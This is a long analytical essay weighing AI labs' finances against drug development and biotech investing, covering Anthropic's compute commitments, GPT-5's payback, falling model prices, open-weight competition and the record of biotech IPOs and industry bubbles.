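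OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so this resembles a late and expensive drug failure, but the consequences were much smaller. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company whose only drug fails in Phase 3 may have nothing left to sell, but a lab keeps its data, code and what its researchers learned, and still sells its older models.

The tests also measured only whether GPT-6.1 Astra was fit to release, not whether it would succeed commercially. GPT-6.2 passed its own tests but reportedly had a weak reception, which came after the lab had spent the money.

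GPT-4.5 is a clearer commercial failure. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model and charged developers $75 for each million tokens (pieces of words) they sent it, 30 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. Within two months, the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service because a new, much cheaper model did as well or better on many tasks. GPT-4.5 worked as designed, but few developers had a use that justified the price.

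Investors in AI labs seldom get an answer as clear as a failed drug trial. When a lab's sales slow, they have to decide whether the model is worse, a rival has cut prices or customers are on holiday. Anthropic's slower third quarter had explanations of all three kinds. A failed trial can wipe out most of a small biotech company's share price in a day, but it also stops investors from putting in more money. After a disappointing model, people can still argue that the next one will do better, and the lab is usually training it already.

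### What Anthropic has already promised to pay

A lab also gives up some of the benefit of paying in stages when it commits to compute years ahead. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases covers about two decades, which would be about $45 billion a year if spread evenly. That is two-thirds of its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. If revenue fell by half, the average yearly commitment would exceed it. The real payments will be uneven, and some won't start until suppliers finish the buildings.

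Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay much of its cloud bill however little it uses. Some of its contracts are also long. Cape Fear Advisors lists a twenty-year lease of a data-centre site in Kentucky, which the owner, TeraWulf, will deliver in 2027 and 2028. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years.

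Anthropic's clearest exit from a spending commitment is in its contract to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice now, it would pay for three more months and avoid about $34 billion. That is roughly 4% of its total commitments, assuming the total includes the whole contract. But SpaceX could also cancel when Anthropic most needs the capacity.

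Anthropic's customers have much more freedom, and according to Kahn many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $83 for every dollar of future purchases its customers had committed to by the end of June.

Customers have so far used that freedom to buy more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Few companies have reported anything close to that, and it is the best evidence that the commitments were sensible. But it covers a year when AI use was growing very fast, and the commitments run for many more years.

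Drug companies also sometimes commit money early to save time. In 2020 several companies manufactured COVID-19 vaccines before their trials had finished, knowing that they might have to throw the doses away. Governments took on much of the financial risk because every month of delay meant more deaths. When AI labs commit early, their investors, lenders and suppliers bear the risk.

### Whether spare capacity can be resold

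Defenders of AI lab spending can reply that a failed drug is worthless, while a lab that has reserved too much compute can rent it to someone else or use it to train its next model.

The three-stage drug can show how much this helps. Suppose the company must sign a fixed contract for the $100 million stage on the first day. If the project fails before that stage, the company sells the unused capacity for whatever it can get.

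| Resale price, as a share of the contract price | Expected spending | Average result if a success is worth $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $52 million | Gain of $20 million |
| 50% | $90 million | Loss of $18 million |
| Nothing | $128 million | Loss of $56 million |

If the company can resell at the full price, it is as well off as if it had paid in stages. It breaks even if it resells at about 74% of the contract price. The reply is right in principle, but its strength depends on the resale price when a lab needs to sell.

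That price is high at present, judging by what Anthropic paid for compute at short notice in the third quarter. A lab with spare machines could probably rent them out for more than it pays, if its contracts allow it. The SpaceX contract is an example. Elon Musk's AI company built the Colossus data centres to train its own Grok models, and now a rival pays to use them.

Reselling should also work if one lab loses customers to another while total demand grows. If Anthropic lost so many customers to OpenAI that it had spare machines, OpenAI would need more capacity to serve those customers.

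If demand for AI fell generally, every lab would have spare machines at the same time and few companies would want to rent them. Resale prices would fall just when the labs needed to sell, as prices for network capacity did after 2000. A large drug company's failures mostly come one at a time, for unrelated biological reasons, whereas labs depend on the same customers' willingness to pay for AI.

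Prices can fall a lot even without a drop in demand. Smaller cloud companies charged around $8 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip when it was scarce in 2023, and many charged close to $2 by late 2024, because suppliers had installed so many more. At a quarter of the contract price, the company in the example loses $37 million on each project.

Some of Anthropic's capacity would be harder to resell than capacity on Nvidia chips. Anthropic has reserved large amounts of capacity on chips designed by Google and Amazon, and customers whose software runs on Nvidia chips would have to adapt it first. Google and Amazon could find other users more easily than Anthropic could, but they would also be trying to fill their own data centres.

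Switching the machines from serving customers to training would keep them busy, but it would bring in no cash to pay the suppliers and would pay off only if the better model later won enough sales. That is a reasonable bet for a lab that has misjudged one year's demand. But if customers in general have decided that AI is worth less than they thought, the lab would be spending more on research for a smaller market. It could return SpaceX's machines after 90 days, but it would still owe rent on the machines it had on twenty-year leases.

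## How long a finished drug or model earns money

A lab with twenty-year leases has to pay for them with models that may sell for only a few months. A drug company waits about a decade for its first sale, but the law then keeps copies off the market for roughly another decade. Early losses are easier to justify when the finished product has years to earn the money back.

### Drugs before and after the copies arrive

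About half of a drug's twenty-year patent term has often passed by the time the drug is approved. US law can restore up to five of those years, as long as no more than fourteen years of protection remain after approval. Regulators also refuse to consider copies of a new kind of pill for the first four or five years, and they don't approve copies of a biological drug (one that living cells make) for twelve. Successful pills tend to be sold in the US for twelve to fourteen years before copies appear.

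A drug's sales fall quickly once its exclusivity ends. US regulators found in 2019 that when one company sold a generic copy, its price averaged 39% below what the original had cost. With four companies the discount was 79%, and with six or more it was over 95%. Pharmacists can usually supply the generic without asking the doctor, so the original loses most of its buyers.

Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor, on sale since 1997, brought in $9.6 billion worldwide in 2011. Generics reached US pharmacies that November, and sales fell to $3.9 billion in 2012 and $2.3 billion in 2013. Sales of Humira, AbbVie's biological drug for arthritis, fell more slowly because biological drugs are harder to copy and pharmacists can't swap in the copies as freely. They dropped from $21.2 billion in 2022 to $14.4 billion in 2023, when US copies arrived, and $9.0 billion in 2024.

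Until generic copies arrive, nearly all of a pill's revenue can go towards marketing and recouping research costs. Gilead's list price for a twelve-week course of Sovaldi was $84,000. Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated in 2014 that manufacturers could make the course for $68 to $136. At those costs, even if insurers had paid only half the list price, Gilead would have spent less than 1% of its revenue from the course on making the pills.

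AI labs have no equivalent protection. A lab can prevent exact copying by keeping its model's weights (the numbers set in training that make the model work) secret, but nothing stops a rival from training an equally good model and selling it for less.

### What GPT-5 earned in four months

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on December 11. Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, working with Exponential View, tried to determine whether OpenAI had earned back the cost of the research in those four months. OpenAI's financial figures cover the whole company, so the researchers treated everything it sold in that period, including ChatGPT and the older models, as one "GPT-5 bundle".

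They estimated revenue of about $6.1 billion, from monthly sales that passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion in December. They based the cost of running the models on a report that OpenAI had kept 33% of its 2025 revenue after paying for that computing. This implies a cost of $8.8 billion for the year, and the bundle's share, with some other equipment, comes to $4.3 billion. Between 40% and 50% of that computing served free users. They assumed that 40% of staff pay went to running the products and the rest to research.

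The study has two versions, which differ a good deal. The first appeared in January 2026, and the researchers revised it on March 6.

| | January version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Running the models | $3.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $2.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
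| Operating result before research | Loss of $0.7 billion | Loss of $0.1 billion |
| Gross margin | 48% | About 30% |

New information led the researchers to raise their estimate of running costs. They also removed the cost of serving free users from marketing, because the March running costs already include it. That cost can reasonably count as either a running cost or advertising, but the choice changes the gross margin a lot. The March result is close to break-even, with a plausible range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. It excludes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%, which would turn it into a clear loss.

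OpenAI's 2025 accounts, published later, provide a check on these estimates. TechSpot's summary lists a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, which gives a gross margin of 43%. The bundle's share of the year's sales and marketing costs would be about $2.7 billion, far above the March estimate, probably because OpenAI includes the cost of computing for free users in marketing. The bundle's share of the company's $1.7 billion loss before research would be $0.8 billion. The January version's operating loss therefore fits the accounts better, but the March margin is a better guide to the cost of serving all users.

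Research costs are harder to assign to a single model. The study counted only what OpenAI spent on research between the release of its previous major model, o3, in April 2025 and the release of GPT-5. That was about $5 billion, compared with about $2 billion of gross profit while GPT-5 was on sale. Earlier work also contributed to GPT-5, and some of the $5 billion will help later models, so the true research cost of GPT-5 could be higher or lower.

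On the accounts' figures, GPT-5 still did not earn back its research spending. VKTR reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research in 2025, compared with the $15 billion the study assumed. Raising the study's estimate for the four months in proportion gives about $6.7 billion. Even at the accounts' higher margin of 43%, the bundle earned back only about 39 cents of each research dollar.

Including GPT-5.2 doesn't change the result either. Its first three months added about $2 billion of gross profit, for a total of roughly $4 billion, but at least two more months of research raised the cost to over $7 billion.

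### Why a loss on one model may still be worth it

Sevilla and colleagues argued that an unprofitable model can show progress, which attracts customers and makes it easier to raise money for a successor that may earn far more, so they did not conclude that GPT-5 was a mistake. They compared OpenAI with Uber, which built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023.

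They also saw ways for labs to earn more from each model. Advertising to ChatGPT's free users could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users, business customers were becoming more important, and running a model was getting cheaper. A few large labs might also be able to keep prices above cost.

Uber's losses paid for a network of drivers and riders that it still had the following year. The comparison works for OpenAI only if it keeps something as durable when it replaces a model. The study compares frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates quickly, and notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

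### Newer models and free ones

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released in the past six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Anthropic often replaces its own models before a rival makes them obsolete. Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, going by the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). If 5.1 was a cheap update, it makes more sense to treat the two as one model with a longer life, but Anthropic doesn't publish what each version cost.

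Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a lab can charge a premium. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day that a proprietary model on public sale had reached the same score on a benchmark index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

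The gap has not narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

The measured length of a lead depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama came out 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, so on Raschka's index it matched GPT-4o in ten weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks and concluded that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. A three-month lead on a benchmark may therefore last longer in the work that customers do.

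Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million tokens it writes. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi a score of 55, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model, which puts further pressure on the price.

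According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the best closed models, which keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up. A task gets much cheaper once an open model can do it, so customers pay a premium for the hardest tasks, which change every few months.

### How fast prices fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents each.

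Prices fall fastest at the start, when a lab most needs the money. The cost of a newly reached score drops 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a lab can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competition and better technology bring the price down. At the average rate, a given score gets 95% cheaper in about 14 months. A pill's price falls that much only after a dozen or more years of exclusivity, and only if several companies copy it.

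The researchers caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of what customers pay for. Businesses also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the work, and those costs may fall more slowly.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) concludes from the same research that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a good answer to the worry that labs will have to sell below cost. But if a lab's price and running cost both fall 13-fold, its profit on each answer also falls 13-fold, and it needs 13 times as many answers to repay the same research spending. Anthropic's revenue has kept growing despite its price cuts, so usage has so far risen fast enough to make up for them across the company as a whole.

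### Paying back $1 billion

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop. To recover that cost with the same gross profit every month, the lab needs to make $1 billion divided by the number of months the model is on sale.

Profit is unlikely to stay level if prices are falling. Suppose instead that the lab sells the same number of answers each month, but its gross profit shrinks by 47% a quarter, in line with the average fall in prices. Each month's profit is then about 81% of the month before, and the first month has to bring in

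first month's profit = cost × (1 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81^n)

where n is the number of months on sale. The table uses unrounded figures.

| Time on sale | Level gross profit needed each month | Monthly revenue that requires at a 30% margin | First month's gross profit needed if it then falls 47% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $250 million | $833 million | $334 million |
| 12 months | $83 million | $278 million | $207 million |
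| 36 months | $28 million | $93 million | $191 million |

If monthly profit stays constant, three years on sale instead of four months cuts the profit needed each month by almost 90%. If profit falls over time, the longer period cuts the profit needed in the first month by less than half, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the first year. A model still on sale after three years is worth little if an equally good one sells for a tiny fraction of the price.

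By either calculation, GPT-5 did not last long enough. At a gross profit of roughly $500 million a month, it would have taken ten months to repay $5 billion, but it was OpenAI's main model for only four.

A drug that cost $1 billion by the time it was approved would need to earn about $11 million in gross profit a month for thirteen years to recover that cost and give investors a 10% annual return. The drug company can also expect sales to grow for several years, while an AI lab's profit on each answer starts to fall almost at once.

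### What a lab keeps when it replaces a model

Defenders of the labs can reply that the real asset is the company, whereas the payback calculation treats the model as the asset. Patients moved to other manufacturers' generics when Lipitor lost its protection, but most ChatGPT users get the next model when OpenAI withdraws one. The lab also keeps its experimental results, its software and much of its staff. On this view, GPT-5 was one version of a product that OpenAI expects to sell for decades, and four months is too short a period to judge it by.

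The argument weakens Amodei's picture of each model as a company with its own profit. If research for one model also helps build the next three, nobody can say what any one of them cost, and a lab can always assign an unprofitable model's losses to its successors. Outsiders then have to judge the lab as a whole.

By that standard Anthropic has done well recently. In early 2025 it took in only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it had an 8% operating margin even after paying to train new models, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI's accounts are less encouraging, since it had about $6.6 billion left after the cost of revenue in 2024 and 2025 combined but spent $27 billion on research.

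A lab builds on what it has learned, but that knowledge also spreads to rivals. Researchers change jobs, companies publish methods, and a rival can learn from a new model by using it. Secrecy may protect a small lead, but doesn't seem to keep rivals from catching up for long. Since 2024, open-weight developers have mostly been two to six months behind at release, and that gap would be growing if experience were hard to copy.

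AI that helps build its own successors would make carry-over much stronger. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The leading lab would have a growing advantage and be worth far more than any model, and investors in second-placed labs would get very little.

Customers are probably a lab's most lasting source of income, though they can leave easily. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compares AI models to cheap steel, which buyers choose on price. Most suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can switch models by editing two lines of code. Only customers who have paid to adapt a lab's model to their own data are firmly tied to it. Amazon's cloud business and Apple have kept high margins in competitive markets, but Dubach thinks model makers cannot build comparable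 switching costs.

Anthropic's figures are better than this argument would predict. By September 2026, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and most of its revenue now comes from models that didn't exist six months ago. Many of those customers must therefore have moved from one Anthropic model to the next, though they could have switched to a rival each time. Dubach also wrote in March that Anthropic expected positive cash flow around 2027 or 2028, but its operations already brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026.

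But for much of that year Anthropic's models were among the best available, so its customers had little reason to leave. The third quarter of 2026 was a mild test of whether customers stay when a rival has the better model, since users disliked some of Anthropic's releases and OpenAI's were strong. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half, although much more slowly than before. This suggests that customers don't leave all at once, but new customers may have replaced some who did leave.

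Better evidence would come from following a fixed group of customers through several releases and recording how much of their AI budget stayed with the lab in the months when a rival led. It would also help to know whether they paid more than an equally capable rival model cost. If they did, the lab would have something like a brand, which can outlast a patent. If research costs fell with each new generation relative to the gross profit it brought in, that would show that knowledge was carrying over too. Anthropic publishes customer retention over twelve months, but that period covers several models and changes of leader, so the figure can't show how retention changed with any one of them.

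## What the record of biotech investing says about early losses

Several AI start-ups have raised billions of dollars before putting anything on general sale, so they have no customers to track from one model to the next. These start-ups are the closest match for young biotech firms, whose shares stock-market investors have been buying since 1980. Those investors' results give some idea of what early losses tend to lead to.

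### AI companies with nothing to sell

In GeekWire in May 2026, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, listed twelve AI labs that were worth billions of dollars but had no commercial product. Together they had raised about $30 billion and were valued at about $127 billion. The table shows four of them.

| Company | Founders | Valuation | Money raised | On offer by May 2026 |
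|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Prometheus | Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj | $38 billion | $16.2 billion | Nothing |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and two others | $32 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, and others | $12 billion | $2 billion | A tool for researchers, in limited release |
| Humans& | Former staff of Anthropic, xAI and Google, and others | $4.48 billion | $480 million | Nothing |

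Humans& reached its valuation four months after its founding, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). AI start-ups that passed a $1 billion valuation in early 2026 were also small, with 189 employees on average, compared with 531 at other start-ups that did so.

Investors in such companies are betting on the founders, who can leave. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026. A biotech firm usually owns a patent on its molecule and keeps it when the chemist resigns. Nvidia has invested in nine of the twelve companies, but this is weaker evidence of their prospects than it looks, because Nvidia gains from selling them chips whether or not their research works.

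Etzioni thinks biotech is a closer parallel than the dot-com companies, which had products but lost money selling them. Like young biotech firms, his twelve companies depend on uncertain science, may need a decade, and will often be sold to a larger company. But biotech investors usually release money in instalments as a drug passes its tests, while the AI investors handed over very large sums at once and can't ask for the unspent money back if early experiments disappoint.

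He also estimated that a single winner would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion, because early-stage investors aim for ten times their money and he expects most of the twelve companies to return nothing. That target is probably too high. Investors hope for a tenfold return on individual bets because they expect to lose on others, and a venture fund that triples its money overall has done very well. Tripling $127 billion would take one winner worth about $380 billion, or several smaller ones.

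The investors' best precedent is OpenAI, which Etzioni says went from no revenue to more than $10 billion in the three years after it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020, but its growth was still extraordinary. Moderna's revenue rose from $60 million in 2019 to $18.5 billion in 2021 because of its COVID-19 vaccine, so Etzioni is wrong that no biotech company has ever grown like that. Both companies are exceptions, and an investor choosing among twelve start-ups needs to know how ordinary ones do.

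### How 319 biotech companies fared

Etzioni's evidence on that point is a Bentley University study, *Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016* (Galkina Cleary, McNamee and colleagues, 2021). It followed 319 companies that were developing medicines when they first sold shares on Nasdaq. It paired each one with a company from another industry that had listed at almost the same time, usually within two days, so both faced the same market conditions afterwards.

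| | Biotech companies | Paired companies |
|---|---|---|
| Median yearly revenue | $10.1 million | $192 million |
| Median yearly net result | Loss of $36.2 million | Profit of $2.9 million |
| Reached a market value of $1 billion at some point | 42% | 40% |
| Ended below their market value on the first day | 54% | 55% |
| Went bankrupt or into liquidation | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Final market value, all companies | $249 billion | $553 billion |
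| Net value created | $93 billion | $411 billion |

The typical biotech company lost money year after year, while the company it was paired with made a small profit. Yet investors were about as likely to see either company's value fall. Galkina Cleary and colleagues concluded that biotech was not disproportionately risky, and that most young listed companies offer the same mix of frequent losses and occasional large gains.

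Biotech did much worse on net value created, which is a company's final market value minus the money it raised from investors and did not pay back. Biotech companies ended up worth about $1.60 for each dollar investors put in, compared with about $3.90 for their partners.

Most of that gap already existed when the companies listed. The biotech companies had raised about $61 billion by then, including the money from the listing, and were worth $122 billion at the end of their first day of trading. So roughly $61 billion of the $93 billion had gone to founders, early backers and people who bought at the offer price. The other companies were already worth $318 billion more than they had raised.

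The study's totals also allow a rough estimate of what later shareholders earned. Investors who bought every biotech company at its first closing price and then paid for all the new shares it issued would have spent about $223 billion. They would have ended with $254 billion, including dividends and share buybacks, a gain of 14% after inflation. The same calculation gives 19% for the other companies. Both gains are small for investments that many people held for years.

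The biotech group's net gain for shareholders was $93 billion, not the more than $100 billion that Etzioni reported. He also said that over half of the companies failed, but he counted every company whose market value fell, and few of those went bankrupt. Some of the others effectively failed too. Of the 110 biotech companies that had left the stock market by the end of 2016, 45 were worth less than $100 million when they left.

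The gains went to a small minority. Only four of the 319 companies had yearly revenue above $1 billion at the end of the study, although 92 had helped develop an approved product. Larger companies had bought half of those 92, so much of the money from successful drugs appears in the buyers' accounts. The study also ends in 2016, only a few years after many of the companies listed, and leaves out the early winners of the 1980s and the companies that listed in the boom of 2020 and 2021.

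### An industry that grew and lost money

Gary Pisano, a professor at Harvard Business School, reached a gloomier conclusion by adding up the accounts of the whole industry. *Gary Pisano*, a strategy+business interview about his research, reports that listed biotech companies as a group lost money over about twenty years while their revenue grew exponentially. They first made a combined operating profit in 2002. Wilan's *The Benefit of Longer-term Biotech Deals* reports that this profit had reached about $2.5 billion by 2004, on sales of just over $35 billion. Without Amgen, the largest company, the total would still have been a loss.

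By 2006 the biotech industry had attracted more than $300 billion of capital over thirty years, according to Pisano's *Can Science Be a Business?* in Harvard Business Review. He blamed the industry's losses on the way investors organized it. Venture investors tend to think about three years ahead, while a drug takes ten or more to develop. They also set up a new company for almost every idea, so each company had to learn for itself what others already knew.

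A 2007 article in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News used Pisano's own figures to argue against him. Adjusted for inflation, biotech companies' research spending per new drug had fallen from $2.0 billion in 1985 to $1.2 billion in 2004, which suggests that their research was becoming more productive. This is a fair reply to the charge that biotech research had not improved, but it doesn't show that shareholders earned enough. A better objection is that biotech industry totals leave out a successful company's profits once a large drug maker buys it.

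Even allowing for takeovers, Pisano's figures show that fast revenue growth does not prove that profits will follow. Biotech had products, customers and rapidly rising sales, but it still took more than twenty years to make a combined profit.

### Booms, crashes and loss-making companies

Biotech shares have also been through several bubbles, or at least booms followed by crashes. Most biotech shares lost three-quarters of their value between the mid-1980s and the end of the decade, according to the economist Burton Malkiel, quoted in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009). An index of biotech companies on the Nasdaq lost more than half its value after March 2000. A widely held fund that tracks American biotech shares fell by almost two-thirds between February 2021 and May 2022.

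If early losses were a sign of a bubble, loss-making companies would be more common among those that list in boom years. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025) records the sales and profits of 1,031 biotech and drug companies that listed in the United States from 1980 to 2025. The table combines his yearly figures for three booms and the years around them.

| Years | Listings per year | Companies with a profit | Companies with no sales |
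|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 1991–92 (boom) | 33 | 17% | 14% |
| 1993–95 | 23 | 19% | 16% |
| 1998–99 | 10 | 25% | 5% |
| 2000 (boom) | 50 | 12% | 20% |
| 2001–03 | 6 | 11% | 33% |
| 2018–19 | 51 | 0% | 71% |
| 2020–21 (boom) | 83 | 4% | 63% |
| 2022–23 | 15 | 0% | 79% |

Most companies were losing money in every period, and loss-making companies were not consistently more common in the booms. None of the 102 companies that listed in 2018 and 2019 made a profit, but a few did in the boom that followed. Companies with no sales were more common after the crash than before it. Although some of the quiet periods contain very few companies, the number of listings is a much better sign of a boom than anything in the companies' accounts. It rose about eightfold in 1991, fivefold in 2000 and by more than half in 2020–21.

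Ritter's figure for companies with no sales in 2021 is 62%, while Etzioni estimates that roughly 80% of that year's biotech listings had no revenue yet. Both could be right. Ritter notes that many biotech companies with sales earn them from research contracts, which Etzioni may not have counted.

Technology companies are a partial exception. In 1999 and 2000, 86% of the technology companies that went public were unprofitable, compared with 57% between 2002 and 2006, so losses were some indication that investors had become too generous during the dot-com boom. Losses have been a less useful sign since then, because 79% of the technology companies that went public between 2017 and 2019 were also unprofitable.

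### How much an early loss can reveal

A warning sign's usefulness depends on how often it appears before failure compared with before success. The likelihood ratio divides the first frequency by the second. A sign with a ratio of 10 is ten times as common among failures as among successes, and a sign with a ratio of 1 is worthless because it is equally common in both.

Suppose that 40% of young research companies eventually fail, and that 90% of the failures and 80% of the successes were pre-revenue when they listed. These percentages are only for illustration. Out of 1,000 companies:

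| | Pre-revenue at listing | Already had revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later failed | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Later succeeded | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

An investor who learns that a company is pre-revenue can narrow the field to 840 companies, of which 360 fail. The chance of failure has gone from 40% to about 43%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, and multiplying the original odds of failure by it gives the same answer:

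(0.4 / 0.6) × 1.125 = 0.75, which is a chance of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%

It would take about thirteen independent signs as strong as a lack of revenue to raise the chance of failure from 40% to 75%. Having revenue is stronger evidence than lacking it, since only 40 of the 160 companies that already had revenue fail, or 25%.

Ritter's data show that 95% of biotech companies that listed between 2001 and 2025 were unprofitable at the time. If 40% of all companies fail, failures make up at most 40 of every 95 unprofitable companies, even if every failure was unprofitable at listing. Knowing that a company was unprofitable can therefore raise its estimated chance of failure from 40% to at most 42%, whatever share of the successes also lost money. Losses at listing are so common that they do little to distinguish future failures from successes.

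The limit is higher for technology companies, because only 68% of them were unprofitable at listing over the same years. The same calculation gives a maximum chance of failure of 59%, and the true figure would be lower if some of the failures had been profitable. Losses can still be stronger evidence for a critic who treats AI labs as technology companies than for one who compares them with biotech.

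The example doesn't support defenders of AI spending either. Their point that many great companies lost money early corresponds to the 80% in the example. But losses were slightly more common among the failures, so learning that a company loses money lowers its chance of success from 60% to 57%.

### The companies that people remember

People often cite Amazon and Uber in arguments about early losses because those companies survived. The early accounts of today's most successful companies show plenty of losses, but a list of those companies leaves out the ones that lost money and disappeared.

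In the early 1990s, the biotech companies Centocor and Synergen were both losing money, and each had high hopes for a drug against sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Both drugs failed. Centocor's shares lost about 90% of their value in little more than a year, and Synergen's lost around two-thirds in a day. Amgen bought Synergen in 1994 for about $250 million. Centocor succeeded with other drugs, and Johnson & Johnson bought it in 1999 for $4.9 billion. An investor in 1993 could not have told from the companies' losses which one would recover.

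Critics select their examples too. Etzioni cites Magic Leap, Quibi and Inflection AI as warnings. Each raised more than $1 billion on its founders' reputations and disappointed, which is why he chose them. His table of twelve AI labs is more useful evidence because he drew it up before anyone knew how the labs would do, so in ten years somebody can count how many succeeded.

A few extreme results can also distort an average that includes every company. Ritter calculated the returns from buying shares at the first closing price and holding them for three years. The 201 life-science companies that listed between 1980 and 2023 without venture-capital backing returned 33.9% on average. Enzo Biochem returned 2,445% and New River Pharmaceuticals 1,606%. Without those two companies, the average is about 14%.

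Ritter's figures can also support either side of the argument over early losses, depending on the years chosen. In an earlier analysis, described by Becker's Hospital Review, 350 biotech companies that listed between 2001 and 2017 beat the market by 14% over three years, although only 6% were profitable when they listed. In his newer figures, which cover 1999 to 2023 and include the booms of 2000 and 2020–21, life-science companies did more than 20 percentage points worse than the market, with or without venture capital.

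Investors may also pay the most for the least proven science. McNamee and Ledley (2013), in *Translational Science by Public Biotechnology Companies in the IPO "Class of 2000"*, studied biotech companies that listed in 2000. Those with the least mature technologies had the highest valuations but developed no products from those technologies over the next ten years. Companies with more established technologies created more value. The study covers a single year of listings at the peak of a boom, but it is an uncomfortable precedent for AI labs that promise to replace the current kind of model with something better.

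### Fama's doubt

Share prices may be no better than losses at identifying a bubble. Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for his work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can spot a bubble in advance. He defines one as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable strong fall. In his view, people call a boom a bubble after it has collapsed and forget the booms that carried on, and no statistical test has reliably distinguished the two beforehand.

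Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* on American industries from 1926 to 2014. In 40 cases, an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases the shares then crashed, defined as a fall of 40% or more at some point in the next two years. They repeated the exercise on 107 cases from 31 countries.

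| Rise over the previous two years | Crashed within two years, United States | Crashed within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, for comparison | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama was right about average returns. In the two years after an American industry's shares had doubled, they neither rose nor fell on average, because continued gains in some industries offset crashes in others. But the chance of a crash was 53%, compared with the usual 14%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7. In other countries it was 50%, compared with 24%, a ratio of about 3. Both ratios are much more informative than the 1.125 for pre-revenue companies. However, the evidence is weaker than it would be from 40 independent cases, because several belonged to the same boom, including four from the dot-com years.

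Knowing that a crash is likely doesn't make it easy to profit from one. In the American cases that did crash, prices rose another 30% on average after the industry first met the test, and peaked about six months later. An investor who had bet against the industry at that point might have run out of money before prices fell.

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the industries that crashed with those that didn't. Before a crash, share prices had usually become more volatile, had risen fastest in the most recent year and had risen most among younger companies. More companies had issued new shares, and the whole stock market was expensive relative to its earnings. The researchers tested eleven characteristics, and six still distinguished the American crashes after they corrected for the possibility that some had matched by luck.

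Sales growth was high in nearly all of the American cases, whether or not a crash followed, which weakens the most common defence of AI share prices. The growth of Anthropic and OpenAI is good evidence that customers want the product, but after doubling, share prices in industries with fast-growing sales have crashed about as often as they have kept rising.

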